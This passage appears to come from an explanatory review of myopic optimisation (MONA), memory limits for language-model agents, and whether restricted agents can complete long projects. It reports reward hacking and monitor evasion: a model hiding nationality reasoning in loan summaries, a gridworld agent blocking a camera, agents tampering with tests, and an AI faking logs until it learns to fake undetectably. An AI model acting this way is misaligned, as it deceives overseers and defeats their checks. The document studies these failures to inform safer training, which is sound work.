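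The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the evasion. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. *MONA Three Month Later* suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it was more likely to discover a hidden method than an open one. If so, developers need to do more than avoid training against a monitor to prevent hidden reasoning.

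Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the cheating took two coordinated steps. They gave the trained model's summaries to a copy that had not been trained on the task. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the trained model, so a slanted summary was enough to cheat. Later, the trained model did better because it had learned to read its own summaries better than the copy.

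### Blocking a camera

The third task uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. A far-sighted agent gains from doing this whenever it has time to push in both boxes, because a run lasts at most 50 steps and the step penalties therefore never exceed 0.5, which is less than the reward for the second box.

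To simulate an overseer, the researchers worked out the best policy for pushing in just one box. They used the value of each position under that policy as the approval, added random noise to represent the overseer's mistakes, and varied the agent's horizon from 1 step to 50.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the job properly, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed longer horizons to perform well. Even when the noise was large, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. But a developer who can't recognise the cheating would struggle to find that horizon, because the measured reward keeps rising after the cheating starts.

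The safe range also depends on how complicated the cheat is. When the boxes were translucent, so that the agent needed two or three to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how long the shortest cheat is.

Bad approval can be worse than none. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval.

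The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this policy with the intended behaviour, so the method can remove a cheat the agent already uses as well as keep the agent from discovering it.

The main weakness of this experiment is that its approval comes from a policy that already solves the task correctly. The experiment shows what a short horizon does when good approval is available, but not whether a person could supply such approval for a task they can't solve themselves.

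A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents with ordinary training tried several such arrangements but never settled on one, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Similarly, in early versions of the coding task, the model rarely cheated under either method. The researchers designed the final tasks to bring out cheating, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

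### Good plans that the overseer can't recognise

MONA can produce an agent that performs better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action accurately reflects the value the overseer would achieve by taking over after it, the agent does at least as well as the overseer from every state. If the approval instead reflects the value under the best possible policy, the agent acts optimally.

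Suppose a courier must make a three-stage journey. The overseer would take the main road, which takes 20 minutes per stage, or 60 in total. Each stage also has a back road that takes 10 minutes. The courier loses 1 point for every minute it travels, and the approval for each choice of road is minus the number of minutes the overseer would need to finish the remaining stages. At the start, the back road scores −10 − 40 = −50 and the main road scores −20 − 40 = −60. The courier takes the back road at every stage and arrives in 30 minutes, half the time the overseer would take.

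A five-minute path also leads to a river, where a ferry reaches the destination in ten minutes. The overseer doesn't know about the ferry. From the river, they would walk back and take the main road, which would take 65 minutes in total. The path therefore scores −5 − 65 = −70, and the courier never takes it, although the whole trip by ferry would take only 15 minutes. Even if the courier knows about the ferry, training gives it no reason to use it.

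This is the main cost of MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with a move in the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played it in 2016, as move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. A one-step agent trained on those players' ratings would probably not have learned to play it.

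Giving up strange moves would have had no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a strange plan with a high score may be an excellent idea or a successful cheat. MONA gives up both kinds of plan, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each kind is and how much damage the cheats would do.

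The overseer can recover some of the loss by asking the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it. The courier could mention the ferry, and the overseer could check the timetable. This gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer, but only about the action it is proposing.

### Counting more than one step

A developer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The agent then maximises

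r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1)r_M + A,

where r₁ to r_M are the rewards for the next M steps and A is the overseer's approval of where the agent will be after them. With M = 2 and no discounting, the courier finds the ferry, because the path and the crossing score −15 and there is nothing left to travel. Two back roads score −20, with another −20 for the overseer's last stage. But the same horizon would also let the agent find any cheat that takes two steps.

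Longer horizons are harder to analyse because rewards beyond the horizon can still influence the agent. With M = 2, the agent's first choice depends on what it will do at the second step, when it will be looking ahead to the third. The reward at the third step therefore affects the first choice indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than planning for the whole task, but can't say exactly what it will do. Performance also doesn't necessarily rise steadily with M.

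The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. An overseer could treat a click, a message or a whole day's work as one step. A longer step gives the agmore freedom, but the agent could also complete an entire cheat within one rated step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one.

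### How much approval should depend on results

An overseer can make better-informed ratings by finding out more about what an action leads to, but this gradually turns MONA back into ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, listed here from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves from there | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
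| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose value they can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecast may rely on a cheat that the overseer hasn't noticed |
| Finishes the task themselves and uses the result | The agent may steer them into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulator |
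| Lets the agent finish in the real world and passes the reward back | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the best choice, because people can judge many plans they couldn't have devised or carried out. The ratings in their coding and loan experiments were predictions of this kind.

The loan task shows how easily the problem returns when approval is based on outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy make the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. Training optimized only a single step, and because the copy was fixed, the two couldn't develop a shared code. The model still learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality in its decisions.

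It is less clear whether approval should come from prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. The original paper mentions them as a possible source, but also warns that traders might notice the hidden information in a loan summary and predict a high reward without explaining why. *MONA Three Month Later* rules out using a highly accurate forecast of this kind because it would bring back the incentive for multi-step cheating. On that view, approval has to rest on reasons that a trusted person understands. A research team could meet this standard by explaining its forecast, but a market price alone doesn't include an explanation.

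### Whether to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the AI systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably detect cheating and correct the reward before the cheating became catastrophic, so better monitoring was the first thing to try.

The MONA paper favors MONA over ordinary training with a monitor when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Under MONA, an agent has no reason to disguise an early step to get more reward from a later one.

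The argument that cheating is rare has since become weaker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) how modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests. But hard-coding an answer can take a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating. The case for MONA depends on how much cheating both needs several steps and escapes detection, which can't be inferred from a general rise in cheating.

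In April 2025, safety researchers comparing ways to limit optimisation also expected short-sighted training to reduce performance, but they were more hopeful about it than about *quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from, say, its best 10 per cent of actions. Quantilization holds the agent back in every action, while a short horizon lets it do each step as well as it can. They thought approval could restore much of the lost planning because an experienced programmer, for example, can recognise a useful test without having thought of it. They also wanted more experiments before deciding whether such agents could compete.

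Some critics doubt that the approach would produce a useful agent. An agent that operates a computer, for example, might learn actions that impress its overseer but achieve nothing. Supporters reply that single mistakes are often easy to correct. If the overseer wrongly approves of clicking "Menu" when the task is to book a table, they can approve of going back on the next step. Supporters would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe and should prevent many simple errors. They argue, too, that a person is easier to fool about the outcome of a several-week project than about one step of it.

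These replies are convincing for booking a table, but less so when an error becomes visible only much later, as it might if an agent chose the wrong design for a large program. The overseer could approve hundreds of sensible-looking steps before anyone found the problem, and MONA would not penalize the original choice for the bad result.

Another objection is that an overseer who can rate every action could just choose the actions. The experiments partly address this objection. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model rated the summaries, and the model trained on those ratings still improved beyond its starting level. However, it was also rewarded for correct decisions, so it had information that its overseer lacked. The coding task is weaker evidence, because only the agent was told to program badly, not the copy that rated its tests. Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare MONA with an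 overseer that chose every action itself, which would show more directly what the training adds.

A one-step agent might also undo its own work, because each step is trained only on the approval it receives. Suppose an overseer tends to approve of adding detail to a short report and of cutting detail from a long one. The agent could add and cut the same paragraph for ever and earn approval each time. Ordinary training would penalise this if the reward came only from finishing the report. Under MONA, the overseer has to notice the loop, so they need to see the history as well as the current draft.

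### Learning the approval

Training a capable agent would take an enormous amount of people's time if they had to rate every step, so developers would probably train another model to predict the ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this on the camera task.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the data Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent, trained with a standard algorithm for neural networks, cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the job properly in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. These numbers come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

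For the new experiment, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded runs. One estimated the probability that an action came from a run with the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it came from a run with cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time.

The low success rate may have little to do with the approval, because this agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The lack of cheating is equally hard to interpret, because an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

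Heath's classifiers also needed correctly labelled examples of cheating. A developer who had those could use them to penalise cheating under ordinary training. MONA is distinctive because it is meant to prevent cheats that nobody has recognised, so a stronger test would train the classifiers on ratings from people who didn't know that the agent could block the camera.

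## Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents now often work through hundreds of steps, and their developers already limit what the agents remember, usually to save computing time. Experiments on these limits come closest to measuring how much performance a modern AI system loses by forgetting. Fewer experiments vary the time horizon used in an agent's training or planning.

### Where the memory is

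A language model produces each token from its trained weights and its *context*, the text it receives as input. It keeps nothing else from one call to the next. A surrounding program, the *harness*, assembles the context for each call from the instructions, the conversation so far, the model's reasoning and any tool output. The model is therefore a memoryless policy, and the agent has a memory only because the harness includes earlier text in each new context.

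The agent may also save notes and files and read them back into its context later. The weights hold what the model learned in training, including any habits training reinforced, but they normally stay fixed while the agent works.

An overseer who wants a "memoryless" agent could mean any of these:

- A *fresh session* for each task, with only the instructions in the context.
- A *truncated context*, which keeps the last few steps and drops the rest. This is a sliding window.
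- A *short summary* of the older text, carried forward. A fact can then survive for as long as each new summary repeats it, as in a finite-state controller.

Practical designs combine these approaches. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a model summarises the earlier rounds once the context passes a set fraction of its limit, while the original request and the latest actions stay unchanged. The harness also trims information as it arrives, for example by reducing search results to snippets.

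### Reasoning in chunks

Models that reason at length before answering normally see all their earlier reasoning. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, to reason without seeing most of it. The model reasons for about 8,000 tokens, and then the harness clears the context. The next chunk starts with the question, the first hundred tokens of the original reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens the model wrote. The model can use up to five chunks, for a total of 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

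A model trained to reason in chunks, with no more than a third of its reasoning in view at once, scored higher on three sets of competition mathematics problems than the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with everything in view. On science questions and programming, it did as well or slightly better. A model trained to stop at 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 per cent lower than the chunked one, so the extra reasoning helped even though the chunked model never had all of it in view.

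The size of the carry-over matters. With 4,000-token chunks, half of each carried over, the model did slightly worse. With 2,000-token chunks, it did clearly worse throughout training, though it still improved on its starting level.

Two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, worked this way without extra training. They roughly matched their usual scores with chunks of 16,000 tokens but scored lower with chunks of 8,000. Aghajohari and colleagues then tested the method on crosswords, looking for a task that would break it, because the solver needs the words it has already filled in. The two models did about as well as usual on 7×7 grids, but their scores dropped on 14×14 grids. A large grid has many answers that can be lost from the text carried between chunks, and each may constrain a later answer.

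The chunks were meant to save computing time. When the model thinks for around 95,000 tokens on average, training takes an estimated 7 months on a single H100 chip with chunks and 27 months without them. The restriction would be a weak safety measure because the model writes the text carried between chunks, and training rewards it for putting useful information there. Even one hidden bit per token would give it far more room than it needs to count hidden tests. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to develop a related design that carries a summary instead of the last words, which would at least give an overseer less to read.

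### When clearing the context helps

Less memory sometimes raises an agent's score. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software. The agent had to split each bill into between 4 and 23 items, and it succeeded only if the items added up exactly to the total. Each use of the software returned a long description of the current form. The table covers 250 attempts, five per bill.

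| What the agent could see | Bills completed | Failures from using outdated information | Failures from stopping too early | Tokens per 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 34 | 9 | 1.48 million |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 6 | 18 | 0.54 million |
| Last five, plus a summary | 91.6% | 4 | 3 | 0.55 million |

With the full history, the agent often acted on an outdated description of a form. Truncating it removed most of those errors, but the agent then lost track of its progress and stopped early twice as often. Adding a summary of the interactions just before the cut-off fixed most of these new problems, and longer summaries did not help further.

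The benefit of truncation alone is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap. Adding the summary has a clearer benefit. The three conditions ranked in the same order for travel bills and for meals and gifts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the summary to a truncated context raised completion only from 92.0 to 94.5 per cent.

This task is easier to do without memory because the agent rarely needs earlier information that it can't look up. The bill stays in its instructions, and the software keeps every item the agent has saved.

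As in the office problem, the gains reflect poor use of memory. An ideal agent would have ignored the outdated forms, so keeping them would not have hurt its performance.

The agent's own reasoning may also be safe to delete. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's past reasoning raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718:

| Type of task | Reasoning kept | All past reasoning deleted |
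|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.691 | 0.692 |
| Office | 0.789 | 0.820 |
| Security | 0.442 | 0.674 |
| Web | 0.585 | 0.685 |

Security tasks account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. Random deletion also raised the average, to about 0.68, so some of the improvement may come from shortening the text in any way, or from chance. A method that chose what to delete had the highest average, 0.738, but lowered the score on code to 0.639.

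This restriction should appeal to an overseer. Past reasoning is the most natural place for an agent to keep a plan that its visible actions don't reveal, and the harness can hide that reasoning from the agent while saving it for the overseer. If the result holds up on more tasks, the restriction might not reduce performance at all.

Two further studies compared kinds of memory. In *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026), keeping an agent's raw history instead of compressing it lowered success by 7.3 percentage points on web shopping and 6.7 on travel planning. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) added a second agent that kept notes for the first. On the τ²-Bench benchmark, the first agent did better when it saw all the notes at every step than when it had none, but 2.8 points worse than when it saw only the relevant ones.

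### More memory and a failing business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) gave agents a simulated vending-machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of recent history in its context, and the agents with more history did worse.

Long inputs, which may confuse a model, don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context filled up after 51 simulated days on average, but its sales stopped only after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.17. A typical failure began when the agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. It then tried to stock the machine, got an error, and spent the rest of the run pursuing an imaginary problem. A longer history might keep such a mistake in the agent's context, but the experiment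 didn't test whether this explains the failures.

Agents with less history could have compensated by taking notes, but they used their note-taking tools no more than agents with more history did. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read one back. The extent to which truncating history hurts performance could therefore change once models learn to use notes well. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current models, and results varied widely from run to run.

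### When forgetting is severe

An agent that operates a phone sees one screen at a time, so it has to remember a price to copy it from one app into another. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested phone agents on such tasks. Without short-term memory, which holds information within a task, the agents were essentially unusable and their measured retention of information fell to zero.

One of them, Agent-S2, also had a long-term memory of tips and shortcuts from earlier sessions. Removing only that memory cut the number of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts from 18 to 10 out of 40 (45 to 25 per cent). This large drop is the closest measurement here of how much performance an overseer would lose by making an agent start every session without memory of earlier ones.

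Whether clearing an agent's context does any harm can depend on whether the agent has notes to work from. In *HyMem* (2026), an agent answers research questions while the harness repeatedly clears its history and keeps structured notes on its goals, its progress and what it has learned about its tools. Removing the notes lowered the agent's score from 63 to 54 per cent on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark and from 32 to 13.4 per cent on GAIA.

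### Restrictions made for efficiency

The developers in these experiments restricted memory to reduce costs and mistakes, not for safety, so they kept whatever the agent needed and dropped the rest. An overseer worried about long deceptions wants to remove information that the agent could misuse, but the agent may need the same information for its work. For example, forgetting what it told a client last week would make it harder for an assistant to maintain a lie or keep a promise.

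The results therefore suggest that an overseer can delete outdated tool output, and perhaps old reasoning, with little or no loss of performance. They don't establish how much performance an agent could lose if the overseer deleted its record of its own dealings with people.

These studies also don't show that forgetting made any agent safer. The researchers measured success, tokens and time, but did not check whether an agent with a truncated context could still tell a test from real work or leave itself a message.

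Efficiency and safety can favour opposite designs. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets the model decide, after reading a tool's output, whether to keep it or replace it with a note. This method greatly reduced the context without lowering success on the main behaviours tested. It suits a developer who pays by the token, but it lets the agent write its own memory, which DeChant's principles for safe memory rule out. The notes are explicit, so an overseer could at least read them and compare them with the original output.

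### Rewarding one turn or several

Standard training on human feedback rewards each reply separately, so a chatbot has little reason to ask a clarifying question, which doesn't answer the request and helps only later. The one-step agent in the tiger example prefers waiting to listening for the same reason.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards that account for later turns in the conversation. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to w turns. The reward depends on how well the whole conversation achieves the user's goal, how much text the user has to deal with, and how engaging a judge model finds the conversation.

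The best test of the horizon is the document-editing comparison, which varies w, the number of future turns considered when scoring a reply. The w = 0 version scores the conversation in the same way as the others but stops at the current reply. Compared with that version, looking one to three turns ahead produced documents closer to the intended one, with less text to read and more interaction, and longer windows generally did better.

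The headline results are less useful for measuring the effect of a longer horizon. In mathematics conversations, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, but the lower figure is for a model that had only been prompted to ask questions, so the gain combines the effects of extra training and a longer horizon. The same problem affects a trial in which 201 people were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with the new model than with assistants trained in other ways.

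An earlier experiment, in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), used conversations of up to five turns and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Training only the last reply gave an average win rate of 44.3 per cent. Training replies at every turn, with credit for how the conversation ended, gave 50.2 per cent with the same algorithm and the same source of opening turns. But last-turn training reached 48.0 per cent when the model was trained on conversations it had generated itself, so the choice of training conversations also mattered.

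This comparison doesn't isolate foresight either. Last-turn training doesn't train the earlier turns at all, whereas myopic training would reward every turn for its immediate quality. The gap was widest at the first turn, 48.4 against 56.2 per cent, and lack of practice could explain that as well as lack of foresight could.

Both studies aimed to make chatbots more helpful, but they also indicate what a developer might lose by training on single replies for safety without a far-sighted overseer. Under MONA, an overseer who knew that a clarifying question would save work later could approve of it at once. Wu and colleagues also tested a judge, but they asked it to rate the immediate helpfulness of single replies, not their value for the rest of the conversation. It did worse than the longer windows. A judge asked to predict that value might close some of the gap.

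A longer horizon also has a drawback. Rewarding a chatbot for how engaging a conversation becomes three turns later gives it an incentive to steer the user towards engaging conversations, even if the user wants something else.

### Myopic traps

A trained model can also be short-sighted in how it chooses its actions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. To find where a book's author went to school, for example, the agent goes from the book to the author and then to the school. A link from the book to its place of publication may look relevant because the question asks "where", but it doesn't lead to the school.

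The researchers knew the complete map for each question, so they could identify such *myopic traps* without running any agent:

1. List every link the agent could follow first.
2. Score each link for how promising it looks, using the same scores that guide a one-step agent.
3. Use the map to check whether the answer is still reachable after following the link, and how far away it is.
4. Call a link a trap if it is among the highest-scoring ones but leads somewhere much worse than another available link.

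They kept only questions with at least one safe first link that led to the answer. Four ways of choosing links gave these results, with the first two columns averaged over three sets of questions and the last covering one harder set, CWQ:

| How the agent chose | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Correct answers on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next link | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
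| Eight best partial paths (beam search) | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Looking two steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE, a deeper search | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The one-step agent's high trap rate follows partly from the definition of a trap, because traps are high-scoring links and the agent picks the highest-scoring link. The trap rate is also an imperfect predictor of how many questions an agent answers correctly. Beam search fell into more traps than one-step choice but answered more questions correctly, probably because it kept other paths open.

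The comparison between looking one step ahead and two is the most informative, because both agents used the same scores. Looking two steps ahead instead of one raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on each of the three question sets. FLARE gained more, but it also used more computation and had a language model judge whole paths, so its extra gain doesn't come from the horizon alone. All the agents that looked ahead could use the true map. The benefit would probably be smaller with an inaccurate map, as in the random worlds of Jiang and colleagues.

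Wang and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models amounts to one-step choice. This is not evidence that such models are safely myopic. In a simulated household with text commands, an ordinary step-by-step agent completed 61.3 per cent of tasks, and one using FLARE, which adds a separate search, completed 77.8 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 per cent without a separate search. Training had apparently put much of the foresight into the model's weights, so an overseer could not remove it by disallowing search.

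### A company run from a memory file

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a simulated software company with $1 million in cash and 500 days to increase that cash. At the start of each simulated week, the harness cleared the agent's context except for its instructions and a memory file it could edit. The researchers chose this design because the open-source harnesses they tried first did not reliably manage such a long history.

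No model ran with its full history for comparison, so the scores don't measure how much the clearing hurt performance. They show what an agent can achieve with notes and a database of company records. Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, although each went bankrupt at least once in three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million, and none of the other 13 models ever finished with more money than it started with.

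Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy near the end, after about 70 resets. This suggests that clearing an agent's context every week would reduce its performance little, but also that an overseer could not rely on weekly clearing to prevent plans lasting more than a week.

The researchers also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both existing harnesses. Both models took far fewer actions per day and did worse. The harnesses differ in their instructions and in how they handle memory, so this result can't be attributed to either difference.

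Another test shortened the run to 50 days, and no model finished with more cash than it started with. The agents could still plan to the end of the run, and early spending had less time to pay off, so the result doesn't show how short-sightedness affects performance. To measure that, the researchers would have to keep the 500 days and have the agent maximise its cash one week at a time.

A simple program that doesn't use a language model scored highest, finishing with $15.8 million. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent usage. Like the robot that goes EAST four times in five, it needs almost no memory or foresight while it runs, because Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulation and keeping the best. The language-model agents had to learn about the market during the run.

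## Whether restricted agents can carry out long projects

An organisation can finish a project that outlasts any one worker's memory or interest, because somebody divides the work and keeps records. If the same is true of AI agents, an overseer could use only memoryless or short-sighted agents and still complete long projects.

The clearest success so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a system solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system used fresh calls of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move,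 and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a run of a million moves is virtually certain to fail. Requiring a three-vote lead for each move raises the chance of a perfect run to 34 per cent, and requiring a four-vote lead raises it to 99 per cent.

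Agents don't need to remember earlier moves in this puzzle because the position of the disks is the complete state. They don't need to look ahead either, because the researchers supplied the strategy. The experiment therefore tests whether restricted agents can carry out a long plan they are given, but not whether they can make one.

People did much worse when they had to work out the plan as they went. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2018), Goldhaber and Evans had 103 programmers work on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns. Each programmer saw only the problem and the notes and code left by earlier programmers. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of total work, the relay solved 4 of 40 problems. That figure understates how well the method works, since 15 of the problems had five or fewer programmers each.

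The longest chain had 41 people, and it failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

### A hundred steps in ten parts

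Suppose a project takes 100 one-hour steps, and a manager divides it into ten parts of ten steps. A different agent does each part, using the manager's instructions and a note from the previous agent. A person reviews each part before the next begins.

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that ruins the project, all ten parts are sound with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. With a 5 per cent failure rate, the figure is 60 per cent. Dividing the work doesn't cause this, because a single agent with the same error rate per step would fail just as often. Dividing it does give the reviewer a chance to send a bad part back. Suppose the reviewer catches a fraction c of the bad parts and never rejects a good one. If a part fails with probability f, the share of accepted parts that are still bad is

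f(1 − c)/(1 − fc).

| Failure rate per part | No review | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 60% | 66% | 90% |

Voting can also help. At a 5 per cent failure rate, repeating each part until one answer leads by two votes raises the project's chance of success to about 97 per cent, for a little over twice the work. But this requires the copies to make different mistakes. If a fifth of the failures come from an error in the manager's instructions, every copy will make those same mistakes, and voting cannot raise the chance of success above about 90 per cent. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle but hard for a chapter of a report.

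Handovers also lose information. Suppose each note preserves any given detail with probability 0.95. A detail from the first part then has only a 63 per cent chance of reaching the tenth, nine handovers later. A shared file would avoid the repeated copying, but the detail would still be lost if nobody had recognised it as worth recording.

Review also takes time. At 12 minutes per step, reviewing each part once takes 20 hours. A reviewer who wants to catch parts that contradict each other, or steps that are harmful only in combination, has to remember the earlier parts. Rereading everything at each review means reading 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 steps, which takes 110 hours, longer than the work itself. With a faster agent that does each step in a minute, the project needs less than two hours of agent time but still at least 20 hours of review.

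### How much long-term planning adds

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that far-sighted AI would have little advantage. If they are right, these drawbacks matter less. Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world or running a company for a decade. They count designing a bridge or writing a program as short-term, because people can judge the finished product.

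Barak and Edelman accept that AI may come to outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. They doubt that only such systems will be powerful in the fields that matter. Their case has six premises:

1. Skill at processing information adds less as the horizon grows, because the world is chaotic. Complex weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks, after which neither does better than the average for the season.
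2. Developers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system.
3. Data and computing power may set limits on performance that a system can't escape by rewriting its own code.
4. Reinforcement learning gets harder as the horizon grows. If each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward falls exponentially.
5. Developers will therefore train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.
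6. Short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is linked to doing well on the short-term objective.

On this view, the contest to worry about is between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AIs. Barak and Edelman imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage, because a strategy too intricate to explain depends on predictions that nobody can make.

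The essay's evidence includes the test scores of Swedish men in different jobs. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. Critics find this the weakest part of the essay. The chief executives still scored higher than about 80 per cent of people, experience matters too, and companies may pay executives so much because small differences in ability have large effects. One reader also objected that science depends on long plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

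The more serious replies concern how long-term goals could arise when nobody asks for them. Suppose a company rewards a coding AI for how well its software appears to run in the first hour. The AI may learn to fake the logs. A month later, the company discovers the fakes and trains the AI on those cases. This teaches it either to stop faking or to fake only in ways that go unnoticed for a month. The training horizon has grown from an hour to a month, although the company wanted only good code. Selection can also lead to long-term goals. If 95 per cent of systems tamper at the first opportunity and 5 per cent hold back because they have long-term goals, a company that discards the tamperers is left with only the systems that have long-term goals.

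Supporters answer that a business suffers from its own faked logs, so it has good reason to find the cause. Critics expect most businesses to settle for whatever makes the visible problem go away.

Critics also doubt that people could rely on short-term AIs for protection. Barak and Edelman suggest using them to monitor other AIs and to secure computer systems against attack. The critics object that once AI outperforms people at short tasks, people will need AI to tell them whether the monitoring works. People would then be like managers who know nothing about software but have to settle disputes between senior engineers who each want only to look good today. In the ten-part project, a reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the agents might catch 20 per cent of bad parts instead of 80, so the review would achieve very little.

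### What later progress has tested

The fourth premise has turned out to be a poor forecast. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it widely to train language models. The exponential decline is real, but how steep it is depends on how reliable the model already is. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it more than a third of the time. Models can therefore be trained on longer tasks as they improve. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* extrapolated the trend to predict that agents might do a week of an expert's software work by early 2027. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person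 a day or more.

This also weakens the fifth premise, because developers have less reason to keep to short-term objectives. It has little bearing on the first premise, since people can still judge a finished program on its merits.

CEO-BENCH, which simulates a software company, comes closer to testing the first premise, and its results are mixed. The strongest models did far better than the rest, but a simple program with fixed prices beat them all, as Barak and Edelman might have predicted. Nobody tested a human executive with AI assistants, which is the comparison needed to evaluate their argument.

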